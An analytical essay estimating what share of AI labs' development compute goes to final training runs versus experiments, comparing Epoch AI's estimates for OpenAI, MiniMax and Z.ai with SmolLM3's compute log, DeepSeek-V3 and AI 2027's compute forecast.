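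The midpoints in this table add up to just under $60 million. With $390 million for GPT-4.5, the total is about $450 million, or 9% of the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's development compute, assuming two-year amortisation.

Denain and Wu put OpenAI's figure at 9.6%, or about $480 million. A small gap is to be expected because the ranges extend further above their midpoints than below, so combining whole ranges tends to give a higher total than adding up midpoints. A lower utilisation figure would also raise the total.

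GPT-4.5 accounts for nearly 90% of the $450 million. The 9.6% estimate therefore depends mostly on the cost of that one training run, and doubling the cost of GPT-4o would raise it by less than one percentage point.

### How wrong the inputs would have to be

| Assumptions | Final runs | Development compute | Final-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the low end, three-year amortisation | $0.14 billion | $6 billion | 2% |
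| All midpoints | $0.45 billion | $5 billion | 9% |
| GPT-4.5 at the high end | $1.25 billion | $5 billion | 25% |
| GPT-4.5 at the high end, one-year amortisation | $1.25 billion | $4 billion | 31% |
| Every model at the high end, $3 per chip-hour, one-year amortisation | $1.74 billion | $4 billion | 43% |
| The same, with 20% utilisation for the FLOP-based models | $2.29 billion | $4 billion | 57% |

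Combining the highest cost for GPT-4.5 with the lowest development total gives a share of 31%, about three times Epoch AI's estimate but still well under half. Final runs become a majority only in the last row, where ten inputs would all have to be wrong in the same direction. Some of these errors could occur together, since a high market price would affect every model, but whether a video model falls at the top of a hundredfold range is unrelated to how OpenAI amortises research.

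No plausible error in a single input would bring the final training runs to half of development compute. For GPT-4.5 alone to cost half of $4 billion, even at $3 per chip-hour, OpenAI would have needed to run 100,000 H100s for about 278 days, and the run apparently lasted five months at most. For $480 million to be half of development compute, the total would have to be less than $1 billion, but training compute alone was $3 billion according to the investor documents.

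The hourly price is the most doubtful input. Epoch AI estimates from electrical power that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to nearly 390,000 at the end of 2024. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, the fleet averaged about 214,000 over the year, which provides about 1.9 billion chip-hours. If those cost $6.8 billion, Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's total compute spending, then OpenAI paid around $3.60 per chip-hour, more than the high end of the price range for GPT-4.5. Perhaps the fleet was bigger than the power-based estimate, or the spending included storage and other services, but OpenAI may simply have paid more than $2 per chip-hour.

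Comparing chip-time instead of spending avoids the question of price. If development took 74% of the fleet's chip-time, the same as its share of spending, it used about 157,000 chip-years in 2024. By the midpoint estimate, GPT-4.5 used 21,000 of them, or 13%, and the other models bring the total to about 16%. By the high estimate, GPT-4.5 alone would have taken 29%. These figures treat an hour on an H100-equivalent as an hour on an H100, which is only roughly right for a fleet with older chips. So the true share could well be nearer 15% than 10%, but final runs are still a small minority.

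The reasoning models might also have cost more than estimates based on their FLOP. Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate long attempts at each problem, which uses chips much less efficiently than ordinary training does. In their work on two Chinese developers, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At 10%, the midpoint for the o-series rises from $6 million to $23 million, which hardly matters. At 1%, it rises to about $230 million, and OpenAI's final-run share rises to 13%. This problem was modest in 2024, when reinforcement learning was still a small part of training, but it gets worse as labs do more of it.

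### What "final" leaves out

The 9.6% covers only runs that directly produced a model OpenAI released or announced. According to OODA Loop, OpenAI did at least two large training runs for Orion, and each fell short of researchers' hopes. Epoch AI counts one run for GPT-4.5. If another was a full-scale attempt that OpenAI abandoned, its cost belongs in the remainder, even though it would have looked like a final run at the time. Adding a second run at the midpoint cost would raise the total to about $840 million, or 17% of $5 billion.

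Two runs at the high-end cost would total $2.4 billion, nearly half of $5 billion and more than half of $4 billion. But they would have occupied 100,000 H100s for 330 days. OpenAI's whole fleet was about that size at the start of 2024, and the company also needed some of it to serve customers.

The $390 million also excludes the preparation for GPT-4.5. Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of a discussion among OpenAI staff, says the project took about two years and included extensive planning and derisking runs. The total cost of creating GPT-4.5 was therefore probably much higher, but the $390 million is the relevant figure for estimating how much compute OpenAI could have moved from the final run to experiments.

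Labs also train models that they never release to the public. Denain and Wu leave out those that a lab serves directly to particular customers, and they don't expect this to change the results much, because such models are probably lightly modified versions of public ones. Omitting a large model that a lab keeps only for internal use would be more serious. It might be as expensive as a released model, and outsiders could easily fail to notice it.

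Some training benefits several models. A lab can use a reasoning model's answers to teach other models, or use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the compute that went into the larger one, but doesn't settle the question. The choice has little effect on the total if the lab released both models, since the total already includes the larger model's run. If the lab released only the smaller one, the more expensive run is counted in the remainder unless it is included in the smaller model's compute.

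Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, had the same difficulty estimating what GPT-5 cost to develop. Early reasoning models such as o1 probably helped OpenAI build GPT-5's reasoning abilities, and some of the work on GPT-5 will help its successors. They found no clear way to assign part of OpenAI's research spending to GPT-5, so they counted all of it from the four months before the model's release, about $5 billion including staff and data. That is more than ten times the midpoint cost of the GPT-4.5 run, but it can't serve as the cost of a training run because it includes all of OpenAI's other research in those months.

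### GPT-5 and the share in 2025

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each new generation of GPT used to take about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to the AI news site Transformer. At 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, that would have cost $1.4 billion.

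Epoch AI's explanation is that additional compute had become more useful in post-training than in pre-training. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed reasoning techniques that made it useful to put far more compute into post-training. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a lab cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a lab that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and still $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold estimate is based on limited data and depends on the benchmark.

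OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too much time and experiment compute, because researchers have to test post-training methods repeatedly and each test takes more compute on a bigger model. OpenAI also lacked enough suitable training data, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

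On this account, a shortage of compute for experiments limited the size of the final run. Moving compute from final runs to experiments would have done little to ease the shortage, since final runs already used only a small part of the budget.

Epoch AI put OpenAI's development spending at about $5 billion for 2024 and projected that it would rise to $9 billion in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues later estimated OpenAI's 2025 development compute at $8.3 billion. If the final runs assigned to 2025 cost $480 million, the same as the year before, their share would have fallen to about 6%. To keep the share at its 2024 level of 9.6%, OpenAI would have had to spend about $800 million on final runs. The leaked audited accounts show research payments of $10.59 billion to Microsoft alone, which suggests that the development total was even larger and the share lower.

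A fall is therefore more likely than a rise, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because GPT-5 was only one of the models in the window. GPT-5.2 followed in December 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues think it may have had a different base model, which would have required another large pre-training run.

Epoch AI's claim that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 is about FLOP, but the final-run share is measured in dollars, and a run that uses fewer FLOP can still cost more. Suppose GPT-5 used half as many FLOP as GPT-4.5, with half of those in reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, and all other training for both models ran at 40%. At the same price per chip-hour, GPT-5 would have cost 25% more. These proportions are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

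### The missing estimates for 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no newer estimate of the share of compute that a frontier lab spends on final training runs. When Epoch AI launched its database of chip users in September 2026, it still referred to its 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which lists its work up to November 24, 2026, includes newer totals for compute spending but no newer split. Anthropic's prospectus gives a good total but, as Tom's Hardware points out, doesn't divide it between training and research.

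Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 chips in Abilene, Texas, over 90 to 120 days. The newspaper estimates the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, based on $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. The arithmetic is right (216 to 288 million chip-hours, or $540 million to $1.01 billion), but OpenAI hasn't confirmed the duration or the price. The estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's 2025 prediction that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

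OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If half of that goes to development, Astra's final run would cost 2% to 4% of the development budget. The hourly price behind that estimate may be far too low if the chips are newer than the H100. At the $9.50 an hour that Nebius lists for a B300, the run would cost $2.1 billion to $2.7 billion, or 8% to 11% of the development budget. Other final runs in the same year would add to either percentage.

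Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next training run to use 400,000 chips, Infobae reports. If that run lasted as long as Astra's, it would cost between $2.2 billion and $4 billion at Infobae's prices. The final-run share would then rise unless OpenAI's development budget at least quadrupled in the meantime.

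## Checking the split against other developers

OpenAI's 9.6% covers one company in one year, and it depends mostly on the cost of GPT-4.5. The best comparison comes from MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong. Z.ai makes the GLM language models, and MiniMax makes language, speech and video models.

### Repeating the estimate for MiniMax and Z.ai

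Denain and Wu used these accounts in March 2026 to repeat the OpenAI estimate. They took total development compute from company filings, so they didn't need to rely on leaks or guess an amortisation schedule. MiniMax, for example, reports its cloud spending on training separately from researchers' pay and from the cost of running models for customers, which appears under cost of sales. The training figure covers model training, architecture experiments, large-scale evaluation and early prototypes.

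For the final runs, Denain and Wu mostly took each model's training compute from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars with the same formula as before. They also kept the one-quarter lag between spending and release.

| | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Spending period | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Release dates of the models | January to December 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
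| Development compute | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final-run share | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final-run cost implied by these figures | $32 million | $27 million |

OpenAI's development budget was more than 20 times as large as either of the other two companies', but all three spent most of their development compute on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu conclude that their OpenAI result was not a fluke.

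The final-run costs are still estimates, because neither the price per chip-hour nor the utilisation is known. Denain and Wu used a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 50,000 times with randomly chosen inputs to see how widely the results spread. Each time, they drew a price, usually between $1.50 and $3.00 per chip-hour, and a utilisation, usually between 15% and 35% for pre-training. If a model's developer hadn't disclosed enough to determine its training compute, they drew that from a range as well.

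The utilisation range is lower than the 40% used for OpenAI's models above. Denain and Wu assume that the companies trained on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower connections between chips.

Each draw applies one price and one utilisation to all of a company's models. If each model had its own values, some cost estimates would be too high and others too low, and the errors would partly cancel. Denain and Wu argue that price and utilisation depend mostly on the market and the period, so an error would affect every model in the same direction. This is convincing for price, but a video model and a language model could easily differ in utilisation.

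### The spending periods don't match

The $141 million appears to cover the wrong months. According to its draft prospectus, MiniMax spent $140.6 million on cloud services for training in 2024, including $103.1 million in the first nine months, which leaves $37.5 million for the last quarter. It spent another $142.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, so the total for October 2024 to September 2025 was about $180 million.

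If Denain and Wu divided by $141 million, their final-run share for MiniMax is too high. Final runs costing $32 million would be 18% of $180 million.

However, other numbers in the study suggest that the 22.6% was calculated from the right total and that the text quotes the wrong one. The study estimates that Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video model, cost $18 million to train and took about 40% of the company's final-run compute, which implies about $45 million for all final runs. If 22.6% is a share of $180 million, final runs cost $41 million, which is close. If it is a share of $141 million, they cost $32 million, and Hailuo 02 would account for 56% of that. The 22.6% is probably sound, though this isn't proof, because the medians of a simulation don't add up exactly.

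Z.ai's figure of $216 million for July 2024 to June 2025 has a similar problem. Epoch AI elsewhere puts Z.ai's development compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025. That would leave only $33 million for the second half of 2024, which is hard to believe because Z.ai's total research and development expense in 2024 was 2.2 billion yuan (about $305 million), according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* from Knowledge Atlas Technology, Z.ai's legal name.

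The $216 million would make more sense as the total for calendar year 2024. It would then be 71% of that year's research and development expense, close to MiniMax's 74%. If Z.ai spent half of it in the second half of the year, it spent about $291 million in the period the study names. Final runs costing $27 million would be about 9% of that instead of 12.3%.

Z.ai's total also leaves out some hardware because, as Denain and Wu explain, it covers only the fees Z.ai paid to outside computing services. Z.ai owns and leases some servers too, but it doesn't separately report in its prospectus what it spent on its own hardware for research. The estimated cost of the final runs covers all of their FLOP, whoever owned the chips, so the omission makes the final-run share look higher than it was.

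The effect is probably small. Knowledge Atlas Technology reports capital expenditure of 462 million yuan (about $64 million) in 2024. If all of it went to research servers with a useful life of five years, they would add about $13 million a year to the $216 million, and the final-run share would fall from 12.3% to 11.6%.

MiniMax doesn't have this problem because it rents all of its development compute. At the end of September 2025, it had only $1.1 million of property and equipment, all of it office equipment and improvements to leased premises.

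### How much depends on Hailuo 02

MiniMax hasn't disclosed enough to estimate Hailuo 02's training compute precisely, so Denain and Wu give a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million for its cost. They consider the $18 million median reasonable because the Hailuo products brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training models that matter to their business. This is weak evidence, since a video model can sell well even if it was cheap to train.

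MiniMax's final-run share would be about 15% using the low estimate for Hailuo 02 and about 41% using the high estimate, assuming a total of $180 million and central estimates for all the other models.

When Denain and Wu exclude the whole Hailuo family, the median share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is close to the figures for OpenAI and Z.ai. But this calculation removes Hailuo's final runs while leaving the experiments behind them in the total, which makes the remaining final runs look like a smaller share. Denain and Wu therefore describe the result as a lower bound. They don't know how much compute MiniMax used to develop Hailuo. If it was 32.7% of the total, the same as Hailuo's share of revenue, the final-run share for the other models would be about 18%.

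Even without Hailuo, the top of the interval is nearly four times the bottom. Price and utilisation account for almost all of this spread. If they were the only uncertain inputs, the interval would run from about 6% to 25%. A few actual cloud contracts would therefore improve the estimate more than better information about the models would.

The cost of reinforcement learning is also uncertain. Denain and Wu don't say whether their results use the 5% to 20% utilisation in the study's main text or the 1% to 10% in its appendix. The geometric midpoints are 10% and about 3%, so the same reinforcement learning would cost roughly three times as much under the appendix's range.

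The effect depends on how much reinforcement learning the companies did. Switching to the appendix's range would raise the cost of a run by about 5% if reinforcement learning was 1% of the model's training FLOP, and by about 44% if it was 10%. A 44% increase for every MiniMax model, including Hailuo, would raise the final-run share from 22.6% to about 33%.

None of these corrections alone makes final runs a majority. MiniMax's final runs would have to cost $90 million, more than twice the central estimate, to reach half of $180 million. Z.ai's would have to cost about four times the central estimate to reach half of $216 million.

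However, Epoch AI used similar assumptions about price and utilisation to estimate all three companies' final runs, so if those assumptions are too low or too high, all three shares are probably wrong in the same direction.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

Denain and Wu also used the three companies to test what they call catch-up growth. A lab at the frontier has many plausible research directions and must run expensive experiments to find out which ones work. A lab that is further behind can learn from the leaders' results by reading their papers, hearing rumours, studying how their models behave, or training on text those models generate. Sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible. Followers should therefore need fewer experiments and be able to use a larger share of their development compute for final runs.

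MiniMax fits this prediction, since its final-run share is about twice OpenAI's. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of using more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, which would be a direct way of learning from a leader. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, because its share is similar to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies, with wide error bars on each.

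The MiniMax figures are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they appear. Much of the gap between MiniMax and OpenAI comes from Hailuo 02, whose cost is very uncertain. A small budget could also produce a high final-run share without any learning from leaders. If a competitive model costs at least $20 million to train, that minimum is 11% of a $180 million budget but 0.4% of a $5 billion one.

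The final-run share is also a poor measure of how much compute followers save. A follower that needs a tenth as many experiments as the leader, and trains its model with a tenth of the compute, would save 90% of the compute for experiments but have the same final-run share as the leader. Z.ai's low share is therefore compatible with large savings. Training on a leader's outputs may even reduce the compute needed for the final run, which would lower the share.

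Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), published two weeks after Denain and Wu's study, asks whether labs with a tenth of the compute can compete at the frontier. It points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, and concludes that learning from the leaders isn't enough to remove the cost of experiments. (The accounts support this only loosely, because the remainder also includes synthetic data and other work.)

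The essay gives several other reasons to doubt that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Working out the method usually takes longer. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team took about seven months to build something similar, and their system was less accurate. Leading labs also learn from smaller ones by reading their papers and hiring their researchers.

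Epoch AI is more optimistic about training on the outputs of frontier models, often called distillation. DeepSeek transferred much of the ability of its reasoning model R1 to smaller models with only about 4 billion tokens. MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can narrow a tenfold compute gap severalfold but not close it. Models trained this way may do well on particular benchmarks and worse on other tasks. Followers will probably still have to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning, which will require more experiments.

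Hugging Face's work on SmolLM3 illustrates why developers still run experiments when they already have a recipe. The company started from the architecture of Meta's Llama models and had a working recipe from SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. But Hugging Face found that moving to 3 billion parameters "meant revalidating everything", and the team ran more than 100 ablations. Published results helped it choose what to test, but it still had to check that each choice worked with its own data and code.

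### The compute log for SmolLM3

Hugging Face also published a breakdown of the chip-hours for SmolLM3's pre-training:

| Use | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training run | 276,480 | 63% |
| Ablations for pre-training | 69,120 | 16% |
| Ablations for mid-training, a later stage with different data | 46,080 | 11% |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | 11% |
| Total | 437,760 | 100% |

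This project's main run used 63% of the compute, compared with roughly 10% to 25% in the estimates for the three companies. Ablations and debugging together used a little more than half as much compute as the main run.

This split is calculated from numbers of chips and days, so it doesn't depend on price or utilisation, but it does depend on what counts as the final run. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, the model's release announcement, gives the training time as 24 days on 384 chips, while the later breakdown counts 30 days because it includes downtime. Using 24 days would make the final run 51% of the total. The breakdown separately lists three days of restart and debugging on all 384 chips, and adding them to the 30 days would raise the share to 69%.

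The breakdown covers only pre-training, so it leaves out post-training and the experiments for it. It also leaves out the compute used for SmolLM2 and for building the datasets, although SmolLM3 depended on both. A company's accounts would include all of this.

### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek gives a precise figure for its final run but no total to compare it with. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, these add up to the stated cost of $5.576 million, which excludes earlier research and ablations.

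Without the total, the size of the excluded work can only be guessed. If DeepSeek had the same final-run share as Z.ai, the development compute behind V3 would have cost about $45 million. It would have cost about $25 million with MiniMax's share and about $9 million with the share from SmolLM3's log.

Even with full records, the excluded work would be hard to define clearly. DeepSeek had already tested two of V3's main architectural features in its predecessor, DeepSeek-V2. V2's training was a final run, because DeepSeek released the model, but it also served as a large experiment for V3. A company that frequently releases models can do some of its testing this way, so its final-run share will look higher than that of a company that keeps its test models private.

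### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

The estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai subtract the cost of the final runs from the total. The remainder therefore includes idle chips, failed jobs and abandoned projects that nobody outside the company knows about. But it also absorbs any error in either figure, and the method can't show what the remainder paid for.

A log like SmolLM3's shows what each block of chip-hours was for, but it covers only the work the developer chose to list. It can easily leave out work done before or outside the project, so it will usually make the final-run share look too high. Subtraction can make that share look too low, for example by missing a released model.

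| Developer | Final-run share | What the total covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | All development compute | Estimated from leaked accounts |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | 12.3% (about 9% if the $216 million is for calendar year 2024) | Outside computing services for development | Estimated, with a total from company filings |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | 22.6% (about 12% without Hailuo's final runs) | All development compute | Estimated, with a total from company filings |
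| SmolLM3 | 63% (51–69% with other definitions) | Pre-training of one model | Logged by the developer |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Unknown | Final run only | Reported by the developer |

Work missing from the log probably doesn't explain the whole gap between SmolLM3 and the companies. The main run would be 10% of the total only if Hugging Face had left out another 2.3 million chip-hours of development work, about 14 times as much as all the ablations and debugging it listed.

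Small open projects also have good reasons to use a larger share of their compute for the final run. The SmolLM3 team had roughly three months and wanted a good model small enough to run on a phone, so it could use a standard architecture and test a limited number of changes. Hugging Face warns that ablations take substantial compute for teams that want state-of-the-art performance, try new architectures or don't have a proven recipe. All three conditions apply to frontier labs. These labs also have many more researchers, some of whom work on ideas that won't appear in the next model, or in any model.

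The split also depends on the size of the tests. SmolLM3 was trained on 11 trillion tokens, a lot for a model with 3 billion parameters, so its final run was very long compared with the ablations. A frontier lab that needs to know whether a method works at the largest scale may have to run near-frontier experiments, and five of those, each with a fifth of the final run's compute, would together use as much compute as the final run.

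The company-level estimates are a better guide to a frontier lab than SmolLM3's log because they cover whole organisations, including the failed and unreleased work that a project log can miss. But MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller than OpenAI, and neither has had to find out by itself what works at the frontier.

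## Breaking down the compute that does not go to final runs

Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's spending on development compute in 2024 went to something other than final training runs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list this 90% as "experimental compute", which they define as training that didn't directly affect the weights (the learned parameters) of a public product. Epoch AI got the figure by subtraction, so it is broader than that definition and includes work that involves no training. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the composition of experimental compute isn't clear, and they found no data on the inference compute that labs use in research.

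If all the compute outside final runs went to experiments, a lab that wanted to run twice as many would have to nearly double its development compute. If most of it went to other work, the lab might be able to run the extra experiments by doing less of that work.

### What the remainder contains

Small ablations and scaling tests are experiments in the ordinary sense. They will probably make up most of the extra experiments that AI coding tools make possible, because each one uses little compute. A lab can replace its least promising ablations with better ones on the same chips, but this improves the experiments without increasing their number.

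Derisking runs are also experiments, but a lab can't easily replace them with tests of new ideas, because they reduce the risk that the final run fails. Suppose a derisking run costs $20 million and the final run costs $390 million, the midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5. The derisking run pays for itself if it lowers the chance of wasting the final run by a little over 5 percentage points.

Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute because labs discard most of the output. AI 2027's forecast suggests that in 2024 OpenAI might have used GPT-4o to generate 500 trillion tokens, graded them, and kept about one in 16, or roughly 30 trillion. Another 5 trillion might have come unfiltered from Orion, the model that became GPT-4.5. OpenAI could then have used all of this to post-train o1 and o3. A lab could save compute by filtering less strictly or reusing old data, but the next model might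 be worse. Generating synthetic data competes with small experiments for compute, since both can run on scattered chips that are too poorly connected for a large training run.

Labs often can't know beforehand that they won't release a model, though training it may look like waste afterwards. OpenAI, for example, presumably hoped to release the result of each of its large runs for Orion. Labs also train some models only for internal purposes, such as writing training data. They could train fewer of these, but that would somewhat hurt the projects that use them.

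Evaluation has to grow with experiments, because researchers learn from an ablation only by measuring whether the change helped. Labs also test models for safety before release. They could free some compute by testing less, but they would know less about the models they release.

Internal inference includes running the AI agents that write code. A lab that cuts this inference frees some chips but loses part of the speed-up that let it prepare more experiments.

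Idle chips are the only part of this compute that a lab could give to experiments without taking anything from other work. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) describes how Anthropic fills gaps in demand at Project Rainier, where Claude runs on a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Most of the chips do inference, but in the evening Anthropic uses some of them for training runs, which it pauses during the day when inference demand rises again.

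Small experiments that can stop and restart could use the same gaps. But Anthropic already trains during at least some of its quiet hours, so it has less spare capacity than the daily cycle suggests.

The categories also overlap. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic says it increasingly uses Claude to run experiments, generate training data and automate evaluations. Compute that Claude uses to generate training data is both internal inference and synthetic data generation, so two honest breakdowns of the same fleet's compute could differ considerably.

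### AI 2027's guess for OpenAI

The only detailed public breakdown of this kind appears to be the one in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025. Its author, Romeo Dean, started from reports of OpenAI's costs, which he took to imply an average of about 250,000 H100s over 2024. He then divided them among six uses and projected the split for a leading AI company through 2027:

| Share of all compute | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
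|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Dean calls this part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast", though he calculates some rows. For monitoring, he assumes that a model that uses a tenth as much compute checks half of all the text going in and out, so he adds the shares for customers and AI researchers and divides by 20. The 4% for experiments has less support, since he doesn't derive it from anything OpenAI reported. It corresponds to about 10,000 H100s running all year, which he considers enough for a range of small and large experiments.

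The experiment share rises because Dean expects AI systems to take over more and more of the research labour. Once that labour is plentiful, progress depends increasingly on the compute available to test ideas. The share of compute for running these systems stops at 6% because a larger share would add to labour that is already abundant and leave less compute for experiments.

In this forecast, the shares of compute going to training runs and to customers each fall by 20 percentage points between 2024 and late 2027, and experiments gain 31 of those 40 points. Neither use loses compute in absolute terms, because the company's fleet grows 60-fold to 15 million H100-equivalents. Compute for experiments grows from 10,000 to more than 5 million H100-equivalents. Most of that increase comes from the 60-fold growth of the fleet, while the higher share contributes a factor of about nine.

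The later columns also depend on the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI systems become superhuman coders in early 2027 and superhuman researchers a few months later. If research automation is slower, the forecast gives little reason to expect the experiment share to rise that much.

### Why the estimates seem to disagree

AI 2027 puts OpenAI's compute use at 40% for training runs and 4% for experiments. Epoch AI's estimate seems to show the reverse, with final training runs taking about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending and the rest of development taking about two thirds.

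The split of spending under OpenAI's labels looks closer to AI 2027's guess. With two-year amortisation, 44% of the reported spending is labelled "training", 29% "research" and 26% inference. AI 2027 allocates 40% to training runs, 25% to synthetic data, experiments and AI researchers together, and 35% to customers and monitoring. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dean also used reports of OpenAI's costs, and OpenAI may have put synthetic data under either "training" or "research".

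OpenAI's "training" label almost certainly covers more than final runs, because $3 billion would be more than six times Epoch AI's estimate of what those runs cost. The label could include failed attempts, trial runs and models that OpenAI never released.

AI 2027's "training runs" category is probably just as broad. Dean describes a four-month pre-training run and two and a half months of reinforcement learning, each on 100,000 H100s. Together they would take about 54,000 chip-years, or 22% of a fleet averaging 250,000 chips. The table lists training runs at 40%, which leaves 18% of OpenAI's compute for training that he doesn't describe.

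Comparing chip-time shows where the two estimates differ. The second column below uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, $2 per chip-hour and an average fleet of 214,000 H100-equivalents. Figures are rounded.

| Share of OpenAI's chip-time in 2024 | AI 2027 | Epoch AI's midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pre-training run | 13% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning models | 8% | 0.2% |
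| Other released models | Not listed | 1% |
| Training not tied to a described run | 18% | Not counted |
| Total | 40% | 11% |

The two estimates nearly agree on the largest run. The biggest difference, the 18%, comes from their definitions. AI 2027 puts all large-scale training in one row, while Epoch AI counts only final runs.

The gap in reinforcement learning compute is harder to explain by differences in definition. AI 2027's estimate is about 60 times Epoch AI's midpoint. Some of the difference arises because AI 2027's figure can include trial runs, but if that were the whole explanation, OpenAI would have spent about 60 chip-hours on trial and abandoned runs for every hour in a final run. Low utilisation could also explain part of the gap, since Epoch AI's midpoint would rise from 0.2% to about 6% if utilisation were 1% instead of 40%. The two estimates probably still reflect a real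 disagreement, which only OpenAI could settle.

They also differ on how much compute went to development. AI 2027's rows for training, data, experiments and AI researchers add up to 65%, compared with 74% from the reported spending. One-year amortisation lowers the 74% to 69%, so this disagreement is small.

Epoch AI doesn't estimate compute for experiments, so its work doesn't directly contradict the 4%. But 4% still seems too low for ablations, scaling tests and derisking runs together. Ten thousand H100s provide about 88 million chip-hours in a year, less than half the midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5's final run. Five test runs, each with a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute, would have used all of those chip-hours, leaving none for the thousands of smaller tests. The 4% is more believable if AI 2027 counts many of the large test runs as training.

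The share of development compute that went to experiments therefore depends enormously on what the word covers:

| What counts as experiments | Share of OpenAI's development compute in 2024 |
|---|---|
| AI 2027's "research experiments" | 6% |
| The same, plus the training that Dean doesn't describe | 34% |
| OpenAI's "research" label | 40% (25–50% for one to three years of amortisation) |
| Everything except final runs | 90% |

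The lowest figure probably leaves out large trial runs, and the highest includes synthetic data, internal use and idle chips. The two middle figures are more plausible, but neither is a measurement. The 18% that Dean doesn't describe could include large runs that failed, and OpenAI may have counted some of its experiments as "training". Any calculation of how many more experiments a lab could run needs to allow for a range at least as wide as the gap between the two middle figures.

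### Research agents as a claim on compute

In 2024, running models for researchers took very little compute. AI 2027 estimates that OpenAI used about 1,000 H100s for this, less than half a percent of its fleet, although the table shows 1%. As a check, Dean divided the resulting output among 1,000 employees and got about 800,000 tokens per person per day, which he converts to roughly 16 minutes of a reasoning model's time.

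Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at a time on its main internal platform. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of that month, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so there were between five and six agents per employee. If that many agents ran around the clock, each employee would have had more than 130 hours of agent time a day. The comparison with Dean's 16 minutes is loose, because agents spend some of their time waiting for programs to finish, but the increase is clearly very large.

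Anthropic hasn't published how many tokens these agents use or what they cost to run, but its amended prospectus gives the value of internal Claude use at the prices customers pay. Rai reports that in April 2026 this value first exceeded the company's monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock-based pay. The value grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

Internal use is worth much more at customer prices than its compute costs. Tom's Hardware's figures imply that Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. Suppose that internal use also costs 15 cents per dollar of value at customer prices, and that in April Anthropic had 4,000 employees who each cost $300,000 a year excluding stock (both numbers are invented). Personnel expenses would then have been $100 million a month, and internal use worth that much at customer prices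 would have cost about $15 million. Anthropic's compute bill for the second quarter was $5.6 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, or nearly $1.9 billion a month, so internal use would have been less than 1% of the bill.

Growing 250-fold in eight months means doubling about once a month. If growth was steady, internal use would have risen about 32-fold between April and September, to $3.2 billion a month at customer prices, or about $470 million in compute costs. That would be around 14% of Anthropic's average monthly compute spending in the third quarter. AI 2027 projected 4% for 2026, but for a different company and a narrower category.

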